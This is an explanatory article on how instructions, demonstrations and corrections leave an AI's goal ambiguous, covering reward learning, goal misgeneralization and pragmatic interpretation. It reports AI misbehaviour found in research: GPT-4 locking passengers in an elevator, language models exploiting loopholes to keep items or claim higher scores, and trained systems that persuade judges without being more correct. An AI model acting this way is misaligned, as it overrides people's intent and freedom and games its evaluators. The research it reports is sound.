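# What Instructions, Demonstrations and Corrections Leave Ambiguous About a Goal

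## What does it mean for a goal to be left ambiguous?

People can convey a goal to an AI system by saying what they want (instructions), by showing the task done (demonstrations), or by stepping in while the system works to change one part of what it does (corrections). Each signal carries information about the goal, but usually not enough to single it out, because a person with a somewhat different goal could have given the same signal. A goal is ambiguous when more than one candidate fits everything the person has said, shown and corrected. A system that adopts the wrong candidate can behave well until it reaches a situation where the intended goal requires a different action.

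Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a seated person. Its user can speak to it ("Stay away"), guide it by hand along the path she wants, or push it while it moves. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scene, in which an arm delivers a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and learns from demonstrations and spoken preferences. The running example in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) is a person who pushes an arm because it tilts the cup or carries it too high.

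### Goals as reward functions

The usual model of a goal is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or course of behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. Losey and colleagues use a weighted sum. The designer lists features of the task, such as how upright a cup is and how close it is to the table, and the user's goal is the weights on those features. Only the user knows the weights, so when the user pushes the robot, the push is evidence about them. Older controllers treated a push as a disturbance to resist or absorb.

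Hwang and colleagues use a set of possible goals small enough to count. Their simulated users care about five features: four distances (from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face) and the orientation of the mug. Each feature has a weight of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means it is irrelevant. For the distances, +1 means closer is better and −1 means farther is better. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the user who cares about nothing.

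Now suppose the user guides the arm along a path that swings away from the laptop and towards the person by the same amount, with the other three features the same as on the direct route. Any goal that ranks the shown path at least as high as the direct one still fits. This rules out every goal that gives closeness to the laptop a higher weight than closeness to the person, leaving 161 of the 242. Some of the remaining goals give weight to closeness to the laptop, some to closeness to the person, and some to neither.

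Those 161 goals are the feasible set, meaning all the goals still consistent with the signals so far. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, define it the same way for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. If a signal implies that one course of behaviour is at least as good as another, then the weights w must satisfy

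w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0,

where Φ adds up the features along each course, counting later steps for less. Each such inequality cuts the space of weights in two and discards one side. What survives all the cuts is the feasible set, and its volume measures how much ambiguity is left. (Probabilistic versions make goals more or less likely instead of discarding them.) New signals can shrink this set or leave it alone, but they can never enlarge it.

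### Error and incapacity are different problems

A smaller feasible set is not always better, because a wrong signal can shrink the set by removing the true goal. If the user pushes the arm away from the laptop and her hand accidentally tips the mug, a robot that treats every part of the push as intentional will conclude that she wants the mug tilted and discard the true goal. This is error rather than ambiguity, which leaves the true goal in the set along with other candidates. The set can shrink in either case, so its size doesn't show whether the true goal is still in it.

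Losey and colleagues found that people pushing a many-jointed arm often change features they didn't mean to, so they restricted learning to the one feature that best matched the push. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem with imperfect demonstrators. They declare a limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator's behaviour might be, and keep every reward function under which the behaviour stays within that limit. Their proofs that more demonstrators bring this set closer to the right one assume that the data never rule out a reward function in the target set, so the guarantee is lost if a declared limit is too strict.

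Errors in specifying a goal also occur in the training of large models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal a developer or user gives is a poor stand-in for the one they intended. In one experiment it cites, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but their answers were not correct more often.

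Incapacity is also different from ambiguity. If the arm drops the mug because its gripper is weak, we learn little about what goal it has acquired. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and that trained alongside an expert partner that always knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incapacity. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Throughout training, "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" had called for the same behaviour.

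### Five kinds of doubt

There is no standard list of the ways a goal can be left ambiguous. The five kinds of ambiguity below are a working list, used here because they help sort the evidence. They overlap, and a single instruction, demonstration or correction often leaves several of them at once.

*Reference ambiguity* is uncertainty about which thing or category the user means. For example, if a user tells a robot arm to "stay away" when a laptop, a table and a person are nearby, she could mean any of them.

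Or she says nothing and guides the arm along a curve that stays far from the laptop and close to the person. As Hwang and colleagues point out, she might care about closeness to the person, distance from the laptop, both, or something else, such as curved paths. This uncertainty about which features of the path matter is *relevance ambiguity*.

Suppose the robot knows that she wants the mug away from both the laptop and the person, and the gap between them is narrow. It still has to know how much closer to the person it may move the mug to get it a centimetre farther from the laptop. This is *trade-off ambiguity*, doubt about how much one aim counts against another. The 242 simulated preferences barely involve it because they give every relevant feature equal weight, which real users are unlikely to do.

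*Reason ambiguity* is doubt about whether a behaviour is wanted for itself or for the sake of something else. When the user presses the arm down towards the table, she may just like the mug carried low, or she may want any spill to be small, in which case there is no point in carrying an empty mug low.

Finally, she says "Keep away from the laptop" while the laptop is open. It is unclear whether the request still applies when the lid is shut, next week, or when the arm is carrying a plate of toast. *Scope ambiguity* is doubt about when, where and for how long a request applies, including in situations nobody thought to cover.

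### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The best-known demonstration that a trained system can end up with the wrong candidate goal comes from CoinRun, a platform video game that researchers built to test whether agents cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts on the left and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward. The agent practised on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, and its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin.

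The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour in every training level, which makes this a case of relevance ambiguity. Putting the coin elsewhere in as few as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

"Go right" was only one possible description of the agent's goal, since the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent carried on through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

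A re-run by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, shows how easy the failure is to miss. Their standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a crude policy of always moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent was mostly bumping into the coin on its way past, and the small difference plausibly comes from its skill at dodging hazards. The team then used its company's proprietary algorithm to generate two candidate goals from unrewarded play in the new levels, and had a person choose between two pictures. After further practice on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The company has an obvious interest in that number, but the result illustrates how little a person may need to add once someone has laid out the rival goals side by side.

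Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues first called this "objective robustness failure" and then adopted Rohin Shah's name for it. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes failures caused by incapacity. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, so a system can meet the definition without representing a goal internally or wanting anything.

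One can distinguish misspecification from misgeneralization by checking how a system scores on the reward that trained it. A system with a misspecified reward scores well while doing something its designers did not intend, whereas a system that has misgeneralized scores badly.

Langosco and colleagues produced reason ambiguity by rewarding an agent for opening chests, which requires keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but in mazes with plenty of keys, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half had no use. Shah and colleagues produced scope ambiguity with a grid game in which an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields when it could have been gathering apples, even after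 the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

### When two goals fit the same training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly when a goal is ambiguous. A training environment comes with a set of distributions, which are the versions of that environment available for training. The environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if, under every one of those distributions, the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. The two objectives diverge substantially if, in some other version of the environment, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U.

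CoinRun with the coin always on the right fits this description. So does the paper's own example, in which an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are both optimal in training. They lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

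Friedl and colleagues then prove that if the environment is ambiguous in this way, a training method that could return any agent that is optimal in training could return one that misgeneralizes. The proof shows only that this is possible, and actual training methods are more likely to produce some of the goals that fit than others. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them including objects that had never been its goal. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a simple score for each object predicted which one an agent would pick more often. Shape tended to influence choices more than colour did, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different target.

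There is a pattern to which candidate goal an agent learns, but it is not yet a reliable rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its training doesn't meet the exact definition of ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training that includes some levels where the rival goals differ. In practice, training stops once a system performs well enough. If those levels are rare enough, a system that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses so little reward that it still meets that standard. The shield-collecting agent is an example, since its training rewarded apples and never shields, but too little reward depended on the difference.

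### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some ambiguity about a goal does not need to be resolved. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that multiplying every reward by the same positive number (as when counting in cents instead of dollars), or adding the same constant to every state, does not change which behaviour is best in any environment. The paper calls this representational unidentifiability. In experimental unidentifiability, two goals explain the behaviour seen so far but would call for different behaviour somewhere else. All five kinds of doubt about the mug are experimental, so watching the user in a well-chosen new situation could in principle reduce them.

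Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose a less strict test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every goal that fits the data leads to the same outcome in that use. If the laptop and the chair never move, and "away from the laptop" and "towards the person" always give the same path, nobody needs to find out which one the user meant.

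Judging this kind of ambiguity harmless requires a forecast of where the system will work, and "go right" would have passed the test on every one of CoinRun's training levels. The user can't guard against a bad forecast just by teaching more in the same environment. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave several goals consistent with that feedback, and telling them apart may require changing the environment.

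## How can words, examples and corrections be compared on one scale?

A robot can compare a guided path with another path by adding up the features of each, such as distance from the laptop, but a sentence like "Stay away" has no such features to add up. To weigh words against paths and pushes, a learner needs a way to work out what each implies about behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides one by treating every signal as a choice among the things the person could have said, shown or done. It assumes she picked that signal because it served her goal at least roughly.

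### Options, grounding and belief

The learner begins with the set of options the person chose from. Sometimes the person can see them all, as when a robot shows her two paths and asks which is better. More often the set is implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and someone who guides a robot's arm along one path could have chosen another.

A *grounding function* then turns each option into robot behaviour, since a reward function scores behaviour and not sentences or shoves. Pressing the off switch, for example, stands for the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still. Leaving the switch alone stands for the path the robot was about to take. For the three signals that matter most here, Jeon and colleagues use these options and groundings:

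| Signal | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Any instruction that makes sense for the task | All the paths consistent with it, each equally likely |
| Demonstration | Any path the robot could follow | That path |
| Correction | Any change to the arm's position at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position, with the same start and end |

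People don't always choose the best option, so the model gives every option some probability and gives better ones more:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward function, and ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for. The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. For an instruction, the reward is the average of r over the paths that fit it.

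The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks better options. Suppose she chooses between two paths, one worth a point more than the other. She picks the better path half the time if β is 0, 73% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 5. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks anything but the best options approaches zero, and the formula becomes the hard inequalities that Larian and colleagues use to define the feasible set.

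Psychologists and economists used this exponential rule long before roboticists did. Jeon and colleagues justify it by supposing that all we know about a person is how far, on average, her choices fall short of the best. Many probability distributions fit that average, and the exponential one adds the least information beyond it. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the person's choice under that function, and rescales the results to add up to one. If there are several signals, it multiplies by one such probability for each. This puts all kinds of signals on a common scale, because each signal becomes a number for each candidate reward function.

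Multiplying the factors is only correct if the signals are independent once the goal is fixed. Jeon and colleagues point out that independence can fail when the person also chooses which kind of signal to give. In one of their simulations, a robot is crossing a grid that contains lava, and every available correction would still take it through the lava. If the person switches the robot off, a learner that considers the corrections she passed up can be more confident that lava is bad. But if she didn't consider which kind of signal to use, the extra inference makes the learner's beliefs worse.

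### The rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that has to get from a start square to a goal square on a small grid with a rug. A candidate reward function has three weights, for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal.

Suppose the person demonstrates a path that goes around the rug and ends at the goal. She could have shown paths that cross the rug, touch its edge or never reach the goal. If the learner assumes she chose the best available path, it can rule out every reward function under which the rug is good, dirt is good or the goal is bad.

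A correction that pushes the robot onto the same kind of path gives the learner much the same information about the rug, but none about the destination. The grounding keeps the end of the path fixed, so every correction the person could have made ends at the goal. Reaching the goal therefore adds the same amount, g, to the reward of every option. The factor exp(β · g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum in the denominator, so it cancels however much the person cares about the goal.

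A signal can only inform the learner about features that differ between the options. So what the learner can infer from a push depends partly on how the engineer wrote the grounding function. If the function had let the end of the path move, the same push would also have been evidence about the destination.

### Six goals for the mug

The example of the arm with the mug of coffee is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the robot considers six goals and initially gives them equal probability. The user may want it to avoid the laptop (L), the person (P), both equally (B) or all electronics (E). She may instead want it to swerve for its own sake (C) or take the shortest path (N).

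She first says "Stay away", which fits the four goals that involve avoiding something. Then, while the laptop and the person are side by side, she guides the arm in a wide curve around them. This fits every goal except the shortest path. Later, as the arm passes between the laptop and the person, she pushes it away from the laptop. This moves the mug closer to the person by the same distance, so the result is worse under P and no better under B. The push fits L, E and C.

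To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the formula gives each signal a likelihood of 0.9 under a goal it fits and 0.1 under a goal it doesn't. L scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and P scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Dividing each score by the total for all six goals, 1.702, gives the robot's final beliefs.

| Goal | "Stay away" | Path shown | Push | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: avoid the laptop | fits | fits | fits | 43% |
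| P: avoid the person | fits | fits | no | 5% |
| B: avoid both equally | fits | fits | no | 5% |
| E: avoid all electronics | fits | fits | fits | 43% |
| C: swerve for its own sake | no | fits | fits | 5% |
| N: take the shortest path | no | no | no | under 0.1% |

The demonstration counted only against N, which "Stay away" had already made unlikely. Without the demonstration, L and E would still have about 43% each. The same curve would have been much more useful if the laptop and the person had been on opposite sides of the table, because L and P would then have called for different paths.

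The push did most of the remaining narrowing between possible goals. Before it, L, P, B and E stood at 24% each. But more pushes around this laptop cannot separate L from E, because the laptop is the only electronic device on the table. The user would have to put a phone on the table too, or say something more specific.

The full formula captures competition between options, which the flat 0.9 leaves out. Jeon and colleagues discuss the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it. But if the person had wanted the robot to stay still, she would probably have said so, and a learner that counts "Stay still" among her options will infer that she wants something else. In the mug scene, a user with goal L could have said "Keep away from the laptop". If the learner counts that sentence as an option, the vaguer "Stay away" becomes evidence against L.

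### Which signal is worth most?

A common scale lets researchers compare how quickly each kind of signal narrows down the goal. Larian and colleagues measured the volume of the feasible set after five signals of a single kind. Demonstrations left the smallest set, then comparisons between two paths, followed by corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration is treated as better than many alternatives, so it supplies many inequalities at once, while each of the other signals supplies only one.

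With unlimited signals, the order changed. Comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections. Demonstrations only show what is best, while a long enough series of comparisons also shows how the person ranks mediocre and bad paths. This test didn't include instructions.

The ranking also depends on how reliable the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with the same β for every kind of signal. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but less informative than comparisons when it was low. An erratic demonstrator chooses from a huge set of possible demonstrations, many of which reveal little about her goal. A comparison has only two options, and the robot can select a pair for which either answer is useful.

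### When the learner assumes the wrong options

The learner has to know what else the person could have done, and it has to guess when those options are implicit. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

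Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids with lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from her own set of paths, and a robot interpreted it using a different set. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with one that knew her real options. The median loss was zero for every class of error they defined, so a wrong set often does no harm.

The exception was a robot whose set of paths only partly overlapped with the person's and contained a better path than any she could show. Its average loss was 2.059, compared with 0.228 when the robot's set contained all of her paths plus a better one, and about zero when the sets partly overlapped but shared the best path. A few very large losses, one as large as 24.7, drove the high average. In the worst cases, the person had two terrible paths available and showed the slightly better one, which was the worst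 path in the robot's set. The robot concluded that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when she actually wanted the opposite.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large set of options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, but she isn't skilled enough to keep the cup upright, so even her best attempt spills some. A robot that assumes she could have shown any path will infer that she wanted a spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot that overestimates a perfectly rational person's options can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing.

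Their own method compares each demonstration only with variants that would have been about as easy or easier to give, such as the same path with random wobbles or fewer joystick commands. Most of these variants spill more coffee than the user did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright. Ten students taught a real robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. The method estimated their goals more accurately than a standard one that assumes they could have given any demonstration.

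I think the conflict between these recommendations is smaller than it looks.

 

The short lists that Jonnavittula and Losey recommend contain only paths the user could have shown, including the one she did show. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, lists of that kind lowered the robot's performance by only 0.04 on average. The severe failures came from lists that included paths she couldn't show and also left out some that she could. A short list therefore looks safer if the designer can be confident that everything on it was available to the user. However, the papers disagree about how short lists affect the robot's own confidence. Freedman and colleagues' robots tended to be overconfident when their lists were too short, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such robots are, if anything, too cautious.

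Even a correct list of options can mislead if many of them are nearly the same. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group also had two near-copies of the right-hand route. The formula predicted that 23% of this group would go left, because three of the four good routes were on the right, but 41% did. A robot using the formula would treat the three similar routes as separate alternatives that a person going left had rejected, and would infer too much from her choice.

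This matters for real robot arms, which can move along a continuous range of paths, many of them nearly identical. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that applying the model directly to demonstrations requires a very large and possibly infinite set of options. In practice the learner works from a sample, and its conclusions depend partly on how the designer drew that sample.

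### When the learner assumes the wrong β

Many systems set β to 1. Ghosal and colleagues show that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the person never makes a mistake, her true goal remains among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the learner uses, but if she makes one, the likelihood of that choice under her true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

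In the mug scene, suppose the user wants the arm to avoid the person (P), and her push was a slip. If the robot uses likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 for the push, its belief in P falls to 5%, and a few more signals could raise it again. If the robot trusts pushes more and uses 0.99 and 0.01, its belief in P falls to 0.5%.

Ghosal and colleagues also estimated β for seven real people by asking them to pursue goals that the researchers already knew. The controls made demonstrations difficult, and the estimated β led to better inferences for demonstrations than the default of 1. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

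In theory, though, a wrong β can be harmless. β only multiplies the reward in the formula, so a wrong value just rescales the rewards the learner infers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that the model is robust to any error in β, but not to even a small error in how heavily the person discounts later rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds that a learner with the wrong β can still rank policies correctly. These results apply to a learner that knows the person's whole pattern of behaviour, generated with a single β, so they offer no guarantee for a robot with five signals, one of them a slip.

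A robot can perform much worse if it misjudges how reliable one kind of signal is relative to the others. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, then made one kind of signal less reliable than the learner assumed. In two grid worlds, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance when that signal was comparisons, ratings or stops. When it was demonstrations, the learner kept only 38% in one world and 50% in the other, even though it had just one demonstration, against 64 comparisons. A single demonstration probably has such a large effect because the formula treats it as a series of choices, one at every step.

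A single β also can't represent a person whose mistakes are all in the same direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained a language model on simulated human preferences between answers to questions that tend to provoke cognitive biases. Three out of four preferences favoured the biased answer. The model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training and about 1.8% afterwards. None of the fixed values of β they tried helped noticeably.

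They then had a second language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for those that seemed likely to. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. The improvement over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases the second model detected well, and at most one point for the four it could barely detect. The preferences alone could not have provided this correction, because a person's behaviour is not enough to separate her goals from her irrationality.

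## What does an instruction leave open?

A sentence, a guided path and a push still left it unclear whether the user wanted the robot to keep the coffee mug away from the laptop or from all electronics. A more specific instruction, such as "Keep drinks away from anything electronic," would settle it. It names the feature that matters, which a path or a push can only suggest, and it covers phones that nobody has put on the table yet. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to talk so AI will learn* that this makes language useful for teaching about rare or dangerous things. For example, a forager can warn a beginner about a poisonous mushroom without having one to show.

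Words are therefore good at reducing relevance ambiguity, but they are much less reliable for conveying which object the speaker means, what she didn't think to mention, how she would trade off her aims, and how far her request extends.

### What the listener has to fill in

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built a small example of referential ambiguity. A simulated robot has a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block, and its task is always to put two of them together. The teacher can name only one attribute of each block. "Put blue next to red" fits two of the three possible tasks, and "Put blue next to plain" fits all three. Six of the 14 possible instructions fit more than one task.

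A teacher can avoid those six. The learner can help too, by restating the task in its own words and adjusting how it uses words when the teacher tells it it has misunderstood. When a careful teacher worked with a learner that adjusted in this way, misunderstandings eventually stopped, while learners that never adjusted kept misunderstanding at a steady rate. But both parties were programs, and the careful teacher knew exactly which instructions were ambiguous, whereas people often don't notice that what they have said has a second reading.

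Instructions also leave out constraints that seem too obvious to state. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025), 35 people looked at eight arrangements of coloured objects on a table with an open box. The researchers had designed the arrangements to follow 12 rules. Each participant then made eight arrangements that followed every pattern they had noticed, and described the patterns in writing. An algorithm inferred rules from the arrangements by finding patterns that random placement would be unlikely to produce.

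| Rule | People whose written description included it | People whose arrangements revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Where each colour goes relative to another, such as green to the east of red | 94% | 100% |
| Objects touch another object of the same colour | 83% | 100% |
| Objects fit into corners | 63% | 88–91% |
| Red and green objects go inside the box | 3% | 74–88% |

Only about one participant in 35 wrote that the objects go inside the box, although most put them there. Participants who wrote that objects "cluster" around a corner didn't all mean the same thing. Some always placed the objects against the walls, and others only put them nearby.

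The comparison between telling and showing is imperfect, because the algorithm had eight arrangements to work with and the researchers had to judge which rules a description expressed. A human reader would probably have put the objects in the box without being told, but a robot may not. A more exact language didn't solve the problem. When the same people wrote their rules in a formal logic they had just learned, only 20% included the touching rules and at most 3% included the box rules.

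Trade-offs are harder to put into words. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, and it overrides the duty to obey orders. In the scenario, an earlier passenger had said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that continued confinement risked doing more harm than good. The law forbids harm but doesn't specify how to weigh a risk of infection against being locked in an elevator.

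An instruction can leave its scope unclear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) discusses a classroom policy that "students cannot use AI for their homework". The policy doesn't clearly prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course material, but it doesn't explicitly allow it either. The policy's author may never have thought about students using AI to study.

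### "Some of the cookies"

Listeners usually fill such gaps by asking why the speaker chose those words. The rational speech act model describes this reasoning in three steps. Sumers and colleagues illustrate them with an example in which Alice tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies."

The first step is to imagine a *literal listener*, who knows only the dictionary meanings of words. To him, "Alice ate some of the cookies" is true if she ate one or more, including all of them. If there were three cookies, he gives one, two and three a probability of 1/3 each. If he had heard "all" instead, he would know that she ate three.

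The second step is a *speaker* who chooses her words with this literal listener in mind:

P(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

Here u is what she says, w is the true state of the world, and U is how useful the words are, which the standard model measures as the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth. The exponential rule is the same one Jeon and colleagues use for demonstrations and corrections, and β again expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. If Alice ate all three cookies, the literal listener gives the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 1/3 after hearing "some". With β at 1, she would say "all" 75% of the time and "some" 25%. If she ate one or two, only "some" is true.

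Finally, the *pragmatic listener* uses Bayes' rule to infer from her words how many cookies she ate. Bob expects her to say "some" with probability 1 if she ate one or two cookies, and 0.25 if she ate three. If he initially considered the three possibilities equally likely, he now gives "all three" a probability of 0.25 / 2.25, or 11%, down from 33%. With β at 3, it falls below 2%. Bob concludes that she ate some but not all, which is more than her words strictly mean.

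The extra information comes from Bob's model of Alice, so it is only as reliable as that model. If she ate every cookie and is embarrassed about it, he will confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

Sumers and colleagues adapt this model to goals by having the speaker try to get the listener the most reward, rather than to inform him. In their setting, a guide in a forest advises someone who will pick one mushroom from each patch he visits. The mushrooms differ in colour and texture, and each feature adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value.

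The guide can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "Spotted is worth +1". A literal listener follows an instruction if the named mushroom is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. Each patch in the study held only three mushrooms, so a description could often single out the best one too. In larger patches, instructions have more of an advantage. But a description remains useful in every later patch where the feature varies.

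Which is better depends on the *horizon*, H, the number of choices the listener will make before he gets more advice. The value of saying u is

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u),

where U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the patch in front of him, and U_future is the average he can expect in patches the guide hasn't seen. Suppose an instruction earns 2 points now and 0.5 in each later patch, while a description earns 1 point in every patch. At H = 1 the instruction is worth 2 and the description 1. At H = 3 they are equal, and at H = 4 the description is slightly ahead, at 1 against 0.875. In the researchers' simulations too, instructions were better when the listener was closely supervised, and descriptions when he had to act alone for longer.

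The researchers then asked people to play the guide. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks chose 2,772 messages in total from menus. Each tourist was about to visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that she couldn't. Participants preferred instructions for tourists with no further patches to visit and descriptions for the rest, as the model predicts.

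This habit helps with scope ambiguity, because the kind of sentence a person uses is evidence about how far she expects it to apply. An instruction suggests that she is thinking about the current patch, and a description suggests that she is thinking further ahead. Sumers and colleagues built a pragmatic listener that estimates the guide's horizon and her values together. Using the participants' messages, it averaged 0.94 points per future choice, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. It also outperformed two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon, one short and one long. It did slightly better than a listener given the true horizon, probably because real guides didn't follow the theory exactly.

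Participants regularly chose the true message even when a false one would have earned more. This departs from the theory, under which a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate, for example by saying that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 when they are worth +1.

The experiment left out much of what makes ordinary requests difficult. The guide and listener agreed on what every word meant, and each description gave the exact value of one feature. Someone who tells a robot that spills are bad hasn't told it exactly how bad they are.

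### Loopholes

A listener can also understand what the speaker wants and deliberately do something else that fits the words. When a parent says "Put down the tablet," a child might put it on the table and keep watching.

Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman, Laura Schulz and colleagues have studied how children and adults exploit such loopholes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) summarises their work, which treats exploiting a loophole as sophisticated because the listener has to represent his own goal, infer the speaker's, notice that they conflict, and find a reading of the request that serves his own. How willing people are to do this depends on who is asking. They may not dare to try it on a boss, and may simply refuse a subordinate.

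Choi and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. In one test, they told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some gold rings". Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials of this kind. But when the researchers asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered more than one. In effect, it acted as the literal listener even though it could do the pragmatic listener's reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited this loophole, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave more than one object.

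Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely to exploit ambiguous grammar. The rule of one card game gave 10 points for a card that was diamond-shaped and white or marked with an H, and 90 points for any other card. Claude's card was a black heart with an H, which earns 10 points if the H alone is enough, but 90 if the card must also be a diamond. Claude described both readings and claimed 90. Across many such rules, it chose the higher-scoring reading more often than chance, though far from always.

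Models also chose among compliance, refusal and a loophole in 36 stories by Bridgers and colleagues. In one, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the loophole is to add one sheet. The models that exploited "some" most in the first test also tended to choose loopholes in these stories. Unlike people's choices, the models' choices did not consistently depend on whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate.

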